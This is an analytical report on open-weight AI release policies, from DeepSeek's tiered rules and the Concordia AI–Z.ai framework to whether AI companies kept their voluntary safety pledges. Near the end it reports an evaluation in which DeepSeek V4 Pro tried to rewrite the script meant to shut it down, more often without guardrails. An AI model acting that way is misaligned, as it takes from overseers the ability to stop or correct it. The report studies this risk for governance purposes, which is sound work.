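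Two weeks was long enough for Z.ai to fix a handful of the worst flaws, warn major software companies and look for serious problems in its own model. It could also improve the refusal training, the stated purpose of the delay. Fasano and colleagues tested the published model and still found its safeguards easy to get past. Nobody outside Z.ai can tell whether the safeguards were worse on 14 August, because the company did not publish a comparison like the one Moonshot later gave for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

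The larger weakness was that Z.ai announced the length of the delay at the start. It could not then extend the delay in response to what testers found without publicly missing its own release date. Z.ai could instead have set a condition for release, for example that the 107 critical flaws had been fixed and users had been given a month to install the fixes. It would then have held the weights until the slowest important repair was done, and outsiders could have checked the ledger to see whether it kept its word.

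Under such a condition, one neglected project could delay the release for months, and a rival could publish first. The customary 90 days would have run from 14 August to 12 November. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, and British testers later found it comparable to Mythos 5 at hacking. Waiting the full 90 days might therefore have kept this level of ability from the public for only about two months, still roughly four times as long as Z.ai waited.

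## DeepSeek's release policy and the Concordia AI–Z.ai framework

Z.ai set a date for releasing GLM-5.3's weights but did not publicly set a condition that the model had to meet first. In November 2026 Z.ai and Concordia AI published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which recommends ways for developers to decide what to release and to whom. On 3 December DeepSeek published a policy for its own models that stated for the first time when it would keep weights private. The policy disappeared from DeepSeek's website the next day.

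### Four dimensions of risk

The Concordia AI–Z.ai framework supplements the broader *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, which Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published in July 2026. The broader framework defines "red lines" (unacceptable outcomes) and "yellow lines" (early warnings that a model needs stronger safeguards). Its red lines cover hacking, biological and chemical threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control over AI.

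Many safeguards in the broader framework, such as checking customers' identities or filtering API inputs and outputs, depend on the developer controlling access to the model. Concordia AI and Z.ai go through the stages of risk management, identify the measures that stop working once weights are public, and suggest alternatives. They limit these suggestions to models whose abilities in a dangerous field approach or match the best available, so that smaller open releases do not face the same burden.

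To judge how close a model is to a red line, a developer considers four dimensions together:

| Dimension | What the developer considers | What changes when the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where people run the model, under what rules and with what oversight | The same weights may end up in a hospital, a bank or an unregulated personal project |
| Threat source | Who or what could cause harm, including malicious users, accidents and the model itself | Anyone can modify the model, and the developer cannot shut anyone out |
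| Enabling capability | Which harmful tasks the model makes possible without extra safeguards | The developer has to consider the most that a well-resourced team could get out of the model with further training |
| Societal resilience | How well society can withstand the harm and recover from it | Defenders get the weights too, and can build their own protections |

The first three dimensions determine how much danger a release creates, and resilience determines how much of that danger society can absorb. A release crosses the threshold when it creates more danger than society can absorb.

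The framework divides threat sources into four groups of people. Ordinary users run what they download and rely on ready-made tools to get around safeguards. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single server. Professional teams can retrain it fully and build agents around it. The best-resourced actors have money, data and expertise comparable to the original developer's. These groups also affect one another, since an ordinary user can download a copy that a professional team has already stripped of its safeguards.

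Resilience includes improving network security, teaching people to recognise disinformation, and requiring companies that make DNA to screen their orders. Because resilience changes over time, a model that is too dangerous to publish today might be acceptable later, even if the model itself stays the same. That is a sensible reason to delay a release instead of ruling it out forever.

But resilience is the hardest of the four to measure, and it differs between countries. Concordia AI and Z.ai refer to the resilience of "the receiving society", but published weights become available in every country on the same day. A developer that had well-defended countries in mind would set the limit too high for places where hospitals and water companies rarely update their software.

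### Why the limit should be lower for open weights

The framework's main recommendation is to treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of measured ability than a hosted one. An open-weight model lacks the monitoring that prevents some of the harm a capable hosted model could do, and it may become more dangerous if someone retrains it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hosted model becomes unacceptable at 60 on a scale of dangerous ability. A determined team could raise an open-weight model's score by 8 points through fine-tuning, and the test is uncertain by 4 points. The developer should then withhold the weights of any model that scores:

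60 − 8 − 4 = 48 or more.

A model that scored 52 could stay on the developer's servers, but the developer should not publish it. The lack of monitoring would lower the limit further, by an amount that is harder to estimate.

Concordia AI and Z.ai give no numbers of their own, but they advise developers to estimate before training how much more dangerous a model would be without its safeguards. They cite evidence that this difference grows with model size, so a margin that was enough for one model may be too small for its successor.

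The Concordia AI–Z.ai framework also acknowledges that open-weight and hosted models differ less sharply in practice. Customers can undo some of a hosted model's safeguards through the provider's fine-tuning service, and the provider sees only part of what people do with the answers. The framework suggests that thresholds for open-weight models could rise over time if outside researchers find threats that the developer missed. This seems a little optimistic because, as the framework points out elsewhere, a fix for an open-weight model helps only if the people running copies choose to install it.

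### What the zones permit

The developer then places the model in one of three zones:

| Zone | When a model belongs there | What the developer may do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even from copies that people have stripped of safeguards or retrained to cause harm | Publish the weights with documentation, and keep a channel open for reports of problems |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only if the developer and the hosting platforms take specific precautions | Widen access in stages, limit it to vetted researchers or particular uses, or offer a hosted version while considering whether to release the weights |
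| Red | The model crosses a red line | Suspend or postpone the release and assess the model again |

Because fine-tuning can remove refusals, a model qualifies for the green zone only if it would be acceptable without them.

The yellow zone is harder to apply. A provider can keep extra precautions around a hosted model for as long as it offers the model, but limits on who gets the weights last only until full publication or a leak. A staged release should end in full publication only if the model has moved from yellow to green, for example because defenders have fixed the most serious weaknesses or further tests have found less danger than the developer feared. The framework does not specify what evidence would be enough, which is also the main gap in Thinking Machines' ladder of access.

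Concordia AI and Z.ai cite the release of GLM-5.3 as an example of choosing a suitable channel, and write that the weights came out only after the safety evaluations and preparations were complete. They do not assign the model to a zone. Z.ai had announced the release date two weeks earlier, and Anthropic later found the model's safeguards easy to bypass. As a co-author, Z.ai was describing its own conduct, so the example would be more convincing if it came from someone else.

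If a developer discovers only after publication that a model belongs in the red zone, it cannot withdraw the weights, so any response has to come from hosting platforms and defenders. The framework suggests watching for indirect signs of trouble, such as misuse of similar hosted models and dangerous derivatives on public platforms. It also advises developers to repeat the relevant tests after a significant change to the training, the tools a model can use or the way they release it. A company following this advice would have to repeat those tests on a hosted model before publishing its weights.

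The framework relies on an overall judgement and sets no separate pass mark for any dimension. Concordia AI and Z.ai accept that developers with different attitudes to risk will reach different conclusions about the same model. That is realistic, but it's a serious weakness in a voluntary system because the company most eager to release a model can also assess it most generously.

### DeepSeek's two approvals

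DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, said its policy was meant to manage the dangers of open weights while keeping their benefits. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* calls the policy internal, and DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of it. 程 (2026) reports in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* that the company reaffirmed in the summary that it would keep releasing open-weight models. It argued that they speed up research, let outsiders check how a model behaves and reduce dependence on any single provider.

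DeepSeek offers its models as a hosted service and as downloadable weights, mostly under the permissive MIT License. DeepSeek's policy requires separate approval for each route, so permission to host a model does not include permission to publish its weights (ChinaTechNews, *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, 2026). Meta's framework, by contrast, applies the same risk levels to both routes.

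The policy covers four risk areas:

- cyberattacks
- chemical and biological weapons
- harmful manipulation of large numbers of people, or of individuals who make important decisions
- loss of control, including models that copy or improve themselves

For each area, DeepSeek tests what a model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards bring the risk down to an acceptable level. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, illustrates the difference between ability and tendency with the example of a model that can deceive people but isn't inclined to. This distinction is useful for a hosted model, whose behaviour the provider controls, but less reassuring for open weights, because someone who fine-tunes a model can change its inclinations and keep its abilities.

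DeepSeek's hosted service has filters that do not come with the downloaded weights, so the policy requires tests without those filters for every model DeepSeek wants to publish. This avoids judging an open-weight release by the behaviour of the filtered service.

Testing with the filters on DeepSeek's servers turned off is still milder than OpenAI's worst-case testing of gpt-oss, because it leaves the model's refusal training in place, and an attacker can remove that too. Concordia AI and Z.ai consider it necessary to test for dangerous abilities under hostile fine-tuning before publishing weights. DeepSeek could meet that standard by adding such fine-tuning to its own tests, but the requirement that the Chinese press described concerns only the service-level filters.

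### Three tiers for each risk area

DeepSeek rates a model by comparing it with two moving reference points, the strongest open-weight model and the leading hosted models. It does this separately for each risk area:

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Normal safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading hosted models | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards, tests without service filters, consideration of a staged release, and approval from the ethics committee |
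| L3 | Equal to or above the leading hosted models | No release unless the red-line analysis finds a sufficient safety margin, which DeepSeek records internally; the ethics committee must also approve |

A red-line analysis assesses how close a model comes to an unacceptable outcome. DeepSeek takes its red lines from the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*. According to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a report from the Shanghai news site Guancha (观察者网), the analysis considers the deployment environment, the threat source and the enabling capability. Those are three of the four dimensions that Concordia AI and Z.ai use. Omitting the fourth, societal resilience, simplifies the analysis but gives DeepSeek no formal reason to delay a release while defenders prepare.

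To see how the tiers work, consider an imaginary model with these invented scores, where higher means more dangerous:

| Risk area | New model | Best open-weight model | Best hosted model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 72 | 65 | 80 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological weapons | 48 | 55 | 70 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 61 | 58 | 60 | L3 |
| Loss of control | 40 | 44 | 52 | L1 |

The new model averages 55.25, slightly below the 55.5 average of the best open-weight scores. An overall rating would therefore make it L1, and DeepSeek could publish it after a normal assessment. Rating each area separately shows that it is better at manipulation than any hosted model. DeepSeek would have to demonstrate a safety margin for manipulation before releasing the weights, and meet the L2 conditions for cyberattacks. The separate ratings are one of the policy's best features, because an attacker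 needs a model that is good at one dangerous task, whatever its average score.

### The L1 limit moves

If a rival then publishes an open-weight model that scores 75 for cyberattacks, the imaginary model still scores 72 but drops from L2 to L1 in that area and no longer needs a red-line analysis there. DeepSeek's own releases can have the same effect. If DeepSeek gets approval to publish an L2 model, that model becomes the strongest available for download, and slightly weaker models can follow it as L1.

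On CyberGym, the test of identifying flaws in real software, Z.ai reported scores of 77.2% for GLM-5.2, 83.3% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 84.5% for GLM-5.3. If this were the only test and these were the only open-weight models, V4 Pro would have been L2 on 27 August 2026 and L1 the next day, when Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights.

A model's level also depends on which test is used. GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than Claude Mythos 5's 83.8% on CyberGym, which would put it in L3. On ExploitBench, a test of developing attacks, it scored 54.4% to Mythos 5's 78.0%, which would put it in L2. DeepSeek would also have to decide whether to include Mythos 5 in the comparison, since Anthropic offers it only to vetted organisations. Excluding such restricted models would make the policy stricter, because a new model would reach L3 at a lower score.

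A moving L1 limit lets DeepSeek concentrate on releases that raise the maximum, but the limit has no ceiling. Once any company has published a model that crosses a red line, DeepSeek could publish others nearly as dangerous without comparing them with the red line. This creates the familiar problem of small additions of risk building up, and it also allows the least careful developer in the world to raise everyone else's limit.

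The L3 limit also rises whenever the leading hosted models improve. Only the red lines stay fixed, and the tiers determine whether DeepSeek has to consult them. The definitions depend on hosted models staying ahead. If an open-weight model took the lead in some area, a new model could be weaker than that one but still match the best hosted model, and so qualify as both L1 and L3.

DeepSeek seems to have recognised part of the problem. 程 reports that its risk estimates must record how severe and how likely each harm is, how uncertain the estimate is, and how much the release adds to the risk, by itself and cumulatively. Recording the cumulative contribution is a good idea, but it doesn't change a model's tier. A simple improvement would be to require a red-line analysis for every model above a fixed score, whatever other companies had already published.

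### Who decides, and what outsiders can check

DeepSeek's AI Science and Technology Ethics Committee approves L2 and L3 releases. It has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee also reviews major changes to the policy and receives reports of serious incidents. It can invite outside experts when it considers it necessary.

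ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek requires the teams that evaluate safety to be independent of those that manage releases. This should make it harder for a team with a launch date to soften an inconvenient result. But the committee that makes the final decision consists of DeepSeek's own staff, some of whom work on the products they would be delaying, so that decision is not independent.

According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026), DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous abilities if the remaining risk is unacceptable. Removing an ability from a finished model is the least dependable of these options, since fine-tuning has often restored such abilities. The L2 conditions partly address this problem, because they require staff to prefer safeguards that still work after release. Of the safeguards DeepSeek lists, filtering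 the training data best meets that requirement.

One of the listed measures, according to 程, is that DeepSeek's licences and terms of acceptable use cover the harms named in the policy. This is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's use of the MIT License, which has no such terms. DeepSeek could publish a separate list of prohibited uses or change the licence.

After a release, DeepSeek plans to follow public reports and research about its models and to receive complaints through a published contact. It can do little more about copies on other people's computers.

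The model card may be the most useful commitment for outsiders. DeepSeek promises that every new model will come with a statement confirming that the company carried out the assessment, so anyone could notice if the statement were missing. It must name the risk areas, summarise the results, including those from outside testers, and give the reasons for the release.

Checking whether the reasons were good would be harder. ChinaTechNews points out that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits. DeepSeek also does not promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin for the strongest models, so readers of a model card might learn that an L3 model had a "sufficient" margin without learning how wide it was. Outsiders had much the same problem with gpt-oss, because OpenAI did not publish its thresholds.

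### The policy disappears

The policy was probably online for less than a day. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* (2026) had reported on it by 21:47 on 3 December. By 17:30 on 4 December, 观察者网 had reported that the document was gone from DeepSeek's transparency page. 观察者网's report relied on saved copies shared on social media.

No news outlet seems to have reported that DeepSeek restored the document or explained its removal. A ChinaTechNews article dated 6 December described the policy as though it were in force and did not mention the removal. DeepSeek may have posted the summary too early or found something to correct. It may also have reconsidered the contents, perhaps because developers responded to the news by asking whether the company was giving up on open weights.

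Until DeepSeek explains the removal, it would be unwise to treat the policy as a firm commitment. Outsiders can still compare DeepSeek's behaviour with the saved copies. If the next model card contains the promised statement, DeepSeek is probably following the policy, even if the document is not back on the website.

### What outside tests found

DeepSeek had also commissioned Concordia AI to evaluate a version of its V4 Pro model, and Concordia AI published the results on 25 November, eight days before the policy appeared. In one test, the model tried to rewrite the script meant to shut it down. It did so 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them, according to ChinaTechNews.

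The higher figure applies to people who download the weights, because they don't get the guardrails. How often a model resists shutdown depends heavily on how testers set up the situation, so neither percentage predicts the rate in ordinary use. Comparing them is more informative, and suggests that a downloaded copy could try to resist shutdown more than three times as often as the hosted model. That supports DeepSeek's decision to test without filters and approve the two routes separately.

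The result also raises a question about the Concordia AI–Z.ai framework, which leaves loss of control out of its list of risks that open weights make worse. Concordia AI and Z.ai say they know of no substantial evidence for including it and promise to add it if such evidence appears. A single test is limited evidence, but Concordia AI itself found that a model resisted shutdown more often when it ran without the safeguards that open-weight users lack. DeepSeek's policy seems wiser on this point, since DeepSeek tests every open-weight candidate for loss of control.

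Concordia AI has an unusually large role here. It helped write the red lines that DeepSeek uses, wrote the open-weight framework with one of DeepSeek's competitors, and evaluated DeepSeek's model at DeepSeek's request. It has published an unflattering result about a company that commissioned its work, which is a good sign, but a second evaluator with different methods might catch mistakes that Concordia AI's red lines and tests share.

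V4 Pro scored low in Thinking Machines' comparison of resistance to misuse, which also suggests that its built-in safeguards are fairly weak. Thinking Machines competes with DeepSeek, and the comparison covers only one test. If the result is representative, DeepSeek's hosted service depends a good deal on filters that people who download the model don't receive.

### Other Chinese developers

Other Chinese companies have concentrated on making their models less dangerous before publishing the weights. 观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent recently announced measures to reduce the hacking ability of their advanced models because of the risks of open release. Moonshot had the same aim with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

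These measures could work well alongside a policy like DeepSeek's. A company whose model was rated L3 for cyberattacks could train a less capable version and publish that instead. But if the company only suppressed the model's hacking ability, the model could score low enough for L1 even though someone could restore the ability with fine-tuning soon after release. Testing the model after hostile fine-tuning would show whether the lower tier was justified.

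### The part official guidance may play

Official guidance from TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, may push companies towards common rules. TC260 published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026. Concordia AI and Z.ai summarise its advice on open models. They attribute the advice to version 2.0 in their text but cite version 3.0 as the reference. By their summary, TC260 wants model developers and open-source communities to draw up shared rules, tell users about the risks and security responsibilities that come with a downloaded model, and state which uses they prohibit.

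Companies can legally ignore these recommendations. They may still matter more than an ordinary voluntary pledge, because Chinese companies have good reason to pay attention to what a national standards body expects, and standards can later become a basis for regulation. The recommendations also cover the communities through which models spread. A platform such as Alibaba's ModelScope could ask uploaders for a risk statement and a list of prohibited uses, which would help preserve a developer's terms when somebody uploads a derivative model.

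DeepSeek's promised model cards would partly satisfy the advice about informing users. The MIT License, which both DeepSeek and Z.ai have used, does not help satisfy the advice about prohibited uses.

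## Company pledges of 2023 and 2024: were they kept?

DeepSeek's policy was online too briefly for anyone to check whether the company followed it. Three earlier pledges have been public long enough to check: the commitments that AI companies made to the White House starting in July 2023, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments they made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the AI Safety Commitments that Chinese companies signed in December 2024. All three are voluntary, and none sets a penalty for breaking it.

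Whether companies kept them is really four questions:

1. Did a company sign?
2. Did it publish what it had promised to publish?
3. Did it do what it had promised to do?
4. Did it do so because of the pledge?

The answers get less certain further down the list. Signatures and published documents are easy to look up, but most safety work happens inside companies, and nobody can observe what a company would have done without signing.

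### What the companies promised

Companies signed voluntary AI commitments to the White House in three rounds (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Stability AI, signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The eight commitments include testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and publishing what models can and cannot do.

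The July version of the pledges covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and every other model then released, so it excluded weaker models no matter how many people could download them. The September version covered models more powerful than the signing company's own best, which brought in developers that trailed the leaders. The companies also promised to protect their weights from theft, but only "proprietary and unreleased" weights, so the promise stops applying once a developer publishes them.

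At Seoul, 16 companies made more specific promises, and four more had joined by 7 February 2025, when the UK government last updated its official page on the commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework stating which risks it would consider intolerable and what it would do if a model posed them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the strongest promise, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards cannot keep the risk below the company's thresholds. The law firm Freshfields noted in *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* that the thresholds were due before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

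The Seoul commitments have no separate rule for open weights. Publishing weights is a form of deployment, so the promise not to deploy should cover it. But the text reproduced in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* also commits the companies to keep checking whether their safeguards are adequate and to add more when needed. An open-weight developer cannot update downloaded copies, so it can keep the spirit of that promise only through worst-case testing before release.

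The Chinese pledge came from the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. Seventeen companies signed it in December 2024, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Z.ai, which had also signed the Seoul commitments. They promised to set up safety teams, test models before release, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models and support safety research. The testing promise matters most for open weights, since several of these companies release the weights of their best models. Unlike the Seoul commitments, the Chinese pledge did not require companies to publish risk thresholds or withhold a model that crossed one.

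### Who published a framework

Twelve of the 20 Seoul signatories have published a framework. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) list six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Z.ai. The other two are harder to classify. IBM summarised its existing practices without setting out how it would manage severe risks, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Counting both as failures gives the total of eight that some accounts use.

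Many of the signatories publish weights, at least for some of their models:

| Signatory | Safety framework |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2023, before the pledge |
| Google | May 2024, days before the pledge |
| Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Cohere, G42 | February 2025, around the deadline |
| xAI | Draft in February 2025, final version in August 2025 |
| IBM | Summary of existing practices only |
| Mistral | None by June 2026 |
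| Z.ai | None by June 2026; co-wrote general guidance in November 2026 |
| 01.AI, MiniMax, Technology Innovation Institute | None in METR's list |

Five of the six companies with no framework at all, all but Inflection, are known mainly for open-weight models. This is a poor record for companies whose releases can't be reversed. But openness may not be the reason, since the five are smaller than Meta and Nvidia, which also publish weights and did produce frameworks. Two of the three Chinese signatories on the list, 01.AI and MiniMax, also had far less reason than an American company to worry about opinion in London or Washington.

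Z.ai's case shows that publishing a safety framework and releasing models cautiously can be only loosely connected. The company missed the deadline by 21 months, and its guidance with Concordia AI is addressed to developers in general. Yet it delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights at some commercial cost, and few companies with a published framework have done the same for an open release.

Stelling and colleagues mention two companies that did not sign at Seoul, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and neither had published a framework by late 2025. So signatories were more likely to publish one, though two companies are a very small comparison group.

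### What the White House signatories disclosed

Wang and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to answer the third question. They divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, worded as closely as possible to the pledges. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored 16 companies on every indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the full team settled the rest.

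The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta both scored 67%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%.

All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which they would do anyway to sell them, but only five reported the results of safety evaluations. The indicator with the highest average score, 92%, was for marking AI-generated images and audio, but half the companies got the points automatically because they made no models that generate images or audio.

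The lowest average score was for protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give it as 17% in one place and 23% in another, because they list Palantir among the companies scoring zero but give it full marks in their detailed table. On either figure, most companies disclosed nothing that earned a point. Secrecy may be sensible here, since details of a company's defences could help a thief.

Meta and Stability AI both scored zero on this commitment. Security matters even for companies that give weights away, because a developer needs to keep a model secret until it has finished testing and decided whether to publish. Someone who steals the weights before then could publish a model that the developer would have withheld.

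Open-weight developers did about as well as the others overall. Meta, IBM, Nvidia and Stability AI, the four signatories that published the weights of their main models at the time, averaged 52%, against 54% for the other twelve. The comparison is rough because the twelve include companies such as Adobe and Palantir, which are not leading developers of language models. Company size seems to have mattered more than whether a company published its weights. Meta matched Amazon, while Stability AI scored 37%, the same as the much-reduced Inflection.

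Meta also argued that it had kept its promise to share information because it had published material about its models' abilities and limits. Wang and colleagues did not accept this, because they counted only information shared beyond public disclosure. Their reading makes sense for hosted models, whose developers may know of a danger they cannot safely announce. It also makes sense for open-weight models, because other developers and governments would benefit from a private warning before the weights are released.

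A company could score zero and still have kept its word, because the companies had not promised to publish evidence of what they did, except under the commitment on public reporting. A point is also weak evidence of quality. Meta got one for protecting children because it worked with child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

There seems to be no comparable study of the Chinese pledge, but one release raises doubts about whether it was kept. In December 2025, a year after DeepSeek had promised to test its models, the publication Transformer reported that the documentation for DeepSeek's V3.2 model did not mention any safety testing before release. DeepSeek may have run tests without publishing the results.

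### What the frameworks commit companies to

A company can keep its Seoul promise to publish a framework even if that framework commits it to very little. Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI therefore scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria. They took the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them into risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance. They scored each criterion from 0% to 100%, giving firm commitments higher scores than phrases such as "we may consider".

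| Company | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% |
| G42 | 24% |
| Meta | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% |
| Microsoft, Amazon | 18% each |
| xAI, Nvidia | 16% each |
| Magic | 11% |
| Naver | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% |

The median was 18%. These are low scores against a demanding standard, since nuclear power has had decades to develop its methods. A fairer test is what other AI companies have already managed. A framework that copied the best-scoring treatment of each criterion from the existing twelve would score 54%, three times the median. (SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third.)

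Central to the Seoul pledge was a promise to say when a risk would be intolerable. Defining how much risk they would accept was among the companies' weakest areas, with all twelve scoring below 25%. Many used words such as "severe" without saying how this would be measured, so outsiders often can't tell what would stop a model from going ahead. The companies did better at describing who makes that decision, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50%.

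Stelling and colleagues judged only the text of the frameworks, and a company may do better or worse in practice. They point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its draft framework had promised to share evaluation results. The draft also set specific limits on dangerous abilities. Grok 4 exceeded the hacking limits in July 2025, and the final framework, published the next month, omitted them.

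Companies write their own frameworks and can change them, so a company that promises to follow its own rules can keep that promise by rewriting the rules. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026. Revision is often sensible because models and tests change quickly, but Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions weakened earlier commitments without a clear explanation.

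### The AI Safety Index

The fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, looks at companies' conduct as well as their documents. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June. Seven outside experts used 37 indicators to grade the companies in six areas. The institute then averaged the grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and a fail is 0.

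| Company | Score | Signed at Seoul | Own framework by June 2026 | Model assessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Yes | Yes | Hosted |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Yes | Yes | Hosted |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Yes | Yes | Hosted |
| Meta | 1.32 | Yes | Yes | Hosted |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | Yes | No | Open-weight |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | No | No | Open-weight |
| xAI | 0.65 | Yes | Yes | Hosted |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | No | No | Open-weight |
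| Mistral | 0.33 | Yes | No | Open-weight |

The seven signatories average 1.45 and the two non-signatories 0.67, but the difference comes from the signatories that went on to publish a framework. The two that signed but did not publish one, Z.ai and Mistral, average 0.61, slightly below the non-signatories. The comparison is also partly circular, because signing the Seoul commitments is itself one of the 37 indicators.

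The gap between hosted and open-weight developers is larger, at 1.78 versus 0.64. Mistral complained to Axios that the index penalises open models (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). It argued that businesses using its models can add the controls they need, and that open models are a check on a few companies deciding what is safe for everyone.

Mistral is right about some of the indicators. One measures whether a company prevents people from disabling safeguards through fine-tuning, which no open-weight developer can yet do reliably. The index also gives little credit for openness, apart from an indicator on support for outside researchers. But the fine-tuning indicator measures a real difference in risk, and openness did not prevent Mistral from publishing the framework it had promised. Three of the four open-weight developers also did not answer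 the institute's survey, so the experts had less information about them.

A different panel might have graded more generously, since Axios notes that several of the experts are prominent in warning about advanced AI. The rankings also depend on what is measured. Meta came just ahead of Google DeepMind when Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks, but well behind it in this index, which also counts research and testing.

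The experts' most serious finding was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause if a model came close to a danger limit. Anthropic, for example, had originally committed to pause on its own, but its newer commitment depends partly on its competitors. Meta had dropped the "Do not release" response from its framework.

It is debatable whether this breaks the Seoul pledge. Each company sets its own thresholds, so it can loosen them and still truthfully say it never exceeded them. But the pledge made no exception for what competitors were doing. Loosening limits in response to competitors creates the same problem as DeepSeek's moving tiers.

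### Did the pledges cause any of this?

If a company behaves well after signing a pledge, that does not show the pledge caused it. Companies choose whether to sign, and those already doing the work give up least by signing. In the White House study, the companies that signed first averaged 69%, while those that signed in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices were closer to the pledge from the start. Their automated searches also went back to the beginning of 2023, so some points may reflect work that companies did before anyone signed.

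Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of the companies that later signed a pledge were already testing for dangerous abilities, compared with 20% of those that did not sign. Two years later the figures are 90% and 50%. The signatories are 40 percentage points ahead, but they were 40 points ahead before the pledge, and both groups improved by 30 points. Comparing the changes gives no sign that the pledge did anything:

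(90 − 60) − (50 − 20) = 0.

This simple comparison could also understate the pledge's effect, because it would not count any improvements that non-signatories made by following the signatories' example. Nobody has published the pre-2023 scores it would need. There are also very few companies to compare, and nearly all the largest Western developers signed.

The same companies have also faced other pressures over this period. Business customers ask about safety before they buy, rivals copy each other's documents, and governments have become more demanding. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body has given leading American developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. A company that hires one this month will appear to be keeping its earlier promises about outside scrutiny, but it is more likely to be responding to the deadline.

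The best evidence that a pledge had an effect is the timing of the Seoul frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already published frameworks before the summit, and *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted only four companies with one that September. At least five open-weight publishers, including Meta, then released theirs in February 2025, the month of the Paris deadline. No law required them to at the time, and it is hard to think of another reason for them all to choose that month.

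The Seoul pledge probably caused several companies to publish frameworks, or at least to publish them sooner. There is much less reason to believe that it changed which models they released. To show that it did, a company would have to identify a release that its framework required it to cancel or delay, and explain what it would otherwise have done. The later updates are harder still to credit to the pledge. The *International AI Safety Report* counted 12 companies that published or revised frameworks in 2025, but by then some governments had begun to turn parts of these practices into law.

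### A parallel from the chemical industry

Researchers have been able to study voluntary pledges more rigorously in other industries. The best-known case is Responsible Care, a programme that the American chemical industry adopted in the late 1980s, after a 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and badly damaged public trust in chemical companies. The industry's main trade association required its members to commit to principles and codes on safety and pollution, but in its early years the programme had no outside checks and no explicit penalties for members that ignored it.

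*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) examined the results using a public register of the toxic chemical releases that American factories must report by law. It compared members with non-members over time, adjusting for differences in size and type of business. Members did not improve faster than other chemical companies, and there was evidence that they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that an industry has trouble regulating itself without explicit sanctions, because a company can enjoy the reputation of membership while leaving the expensive work to others.

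The AI pledges have the same weakness, and it is worse in one way because no organisation can expel a company from the Seoul commitments, while the chemical association could at least threaten to expel a member. Like Responsible Care, the three pledges also attracted companies under public pressure to look responsible.

But the comparison has limits. Pollution happens every day and people can measure it in tonnes. The AI pledges are mainly about rare disasters, so a careless company may go for years without causing one, and a low number of accidents is weak evidence of which companies are keeping their word. The AI companies also publish frameworks that outsiders can read and criticise, which puts some pressure on their reputations. An open-weight developer cannot take back a model after releasing it, whereas a chemical company that neglects its promises can still clean up its factory later.

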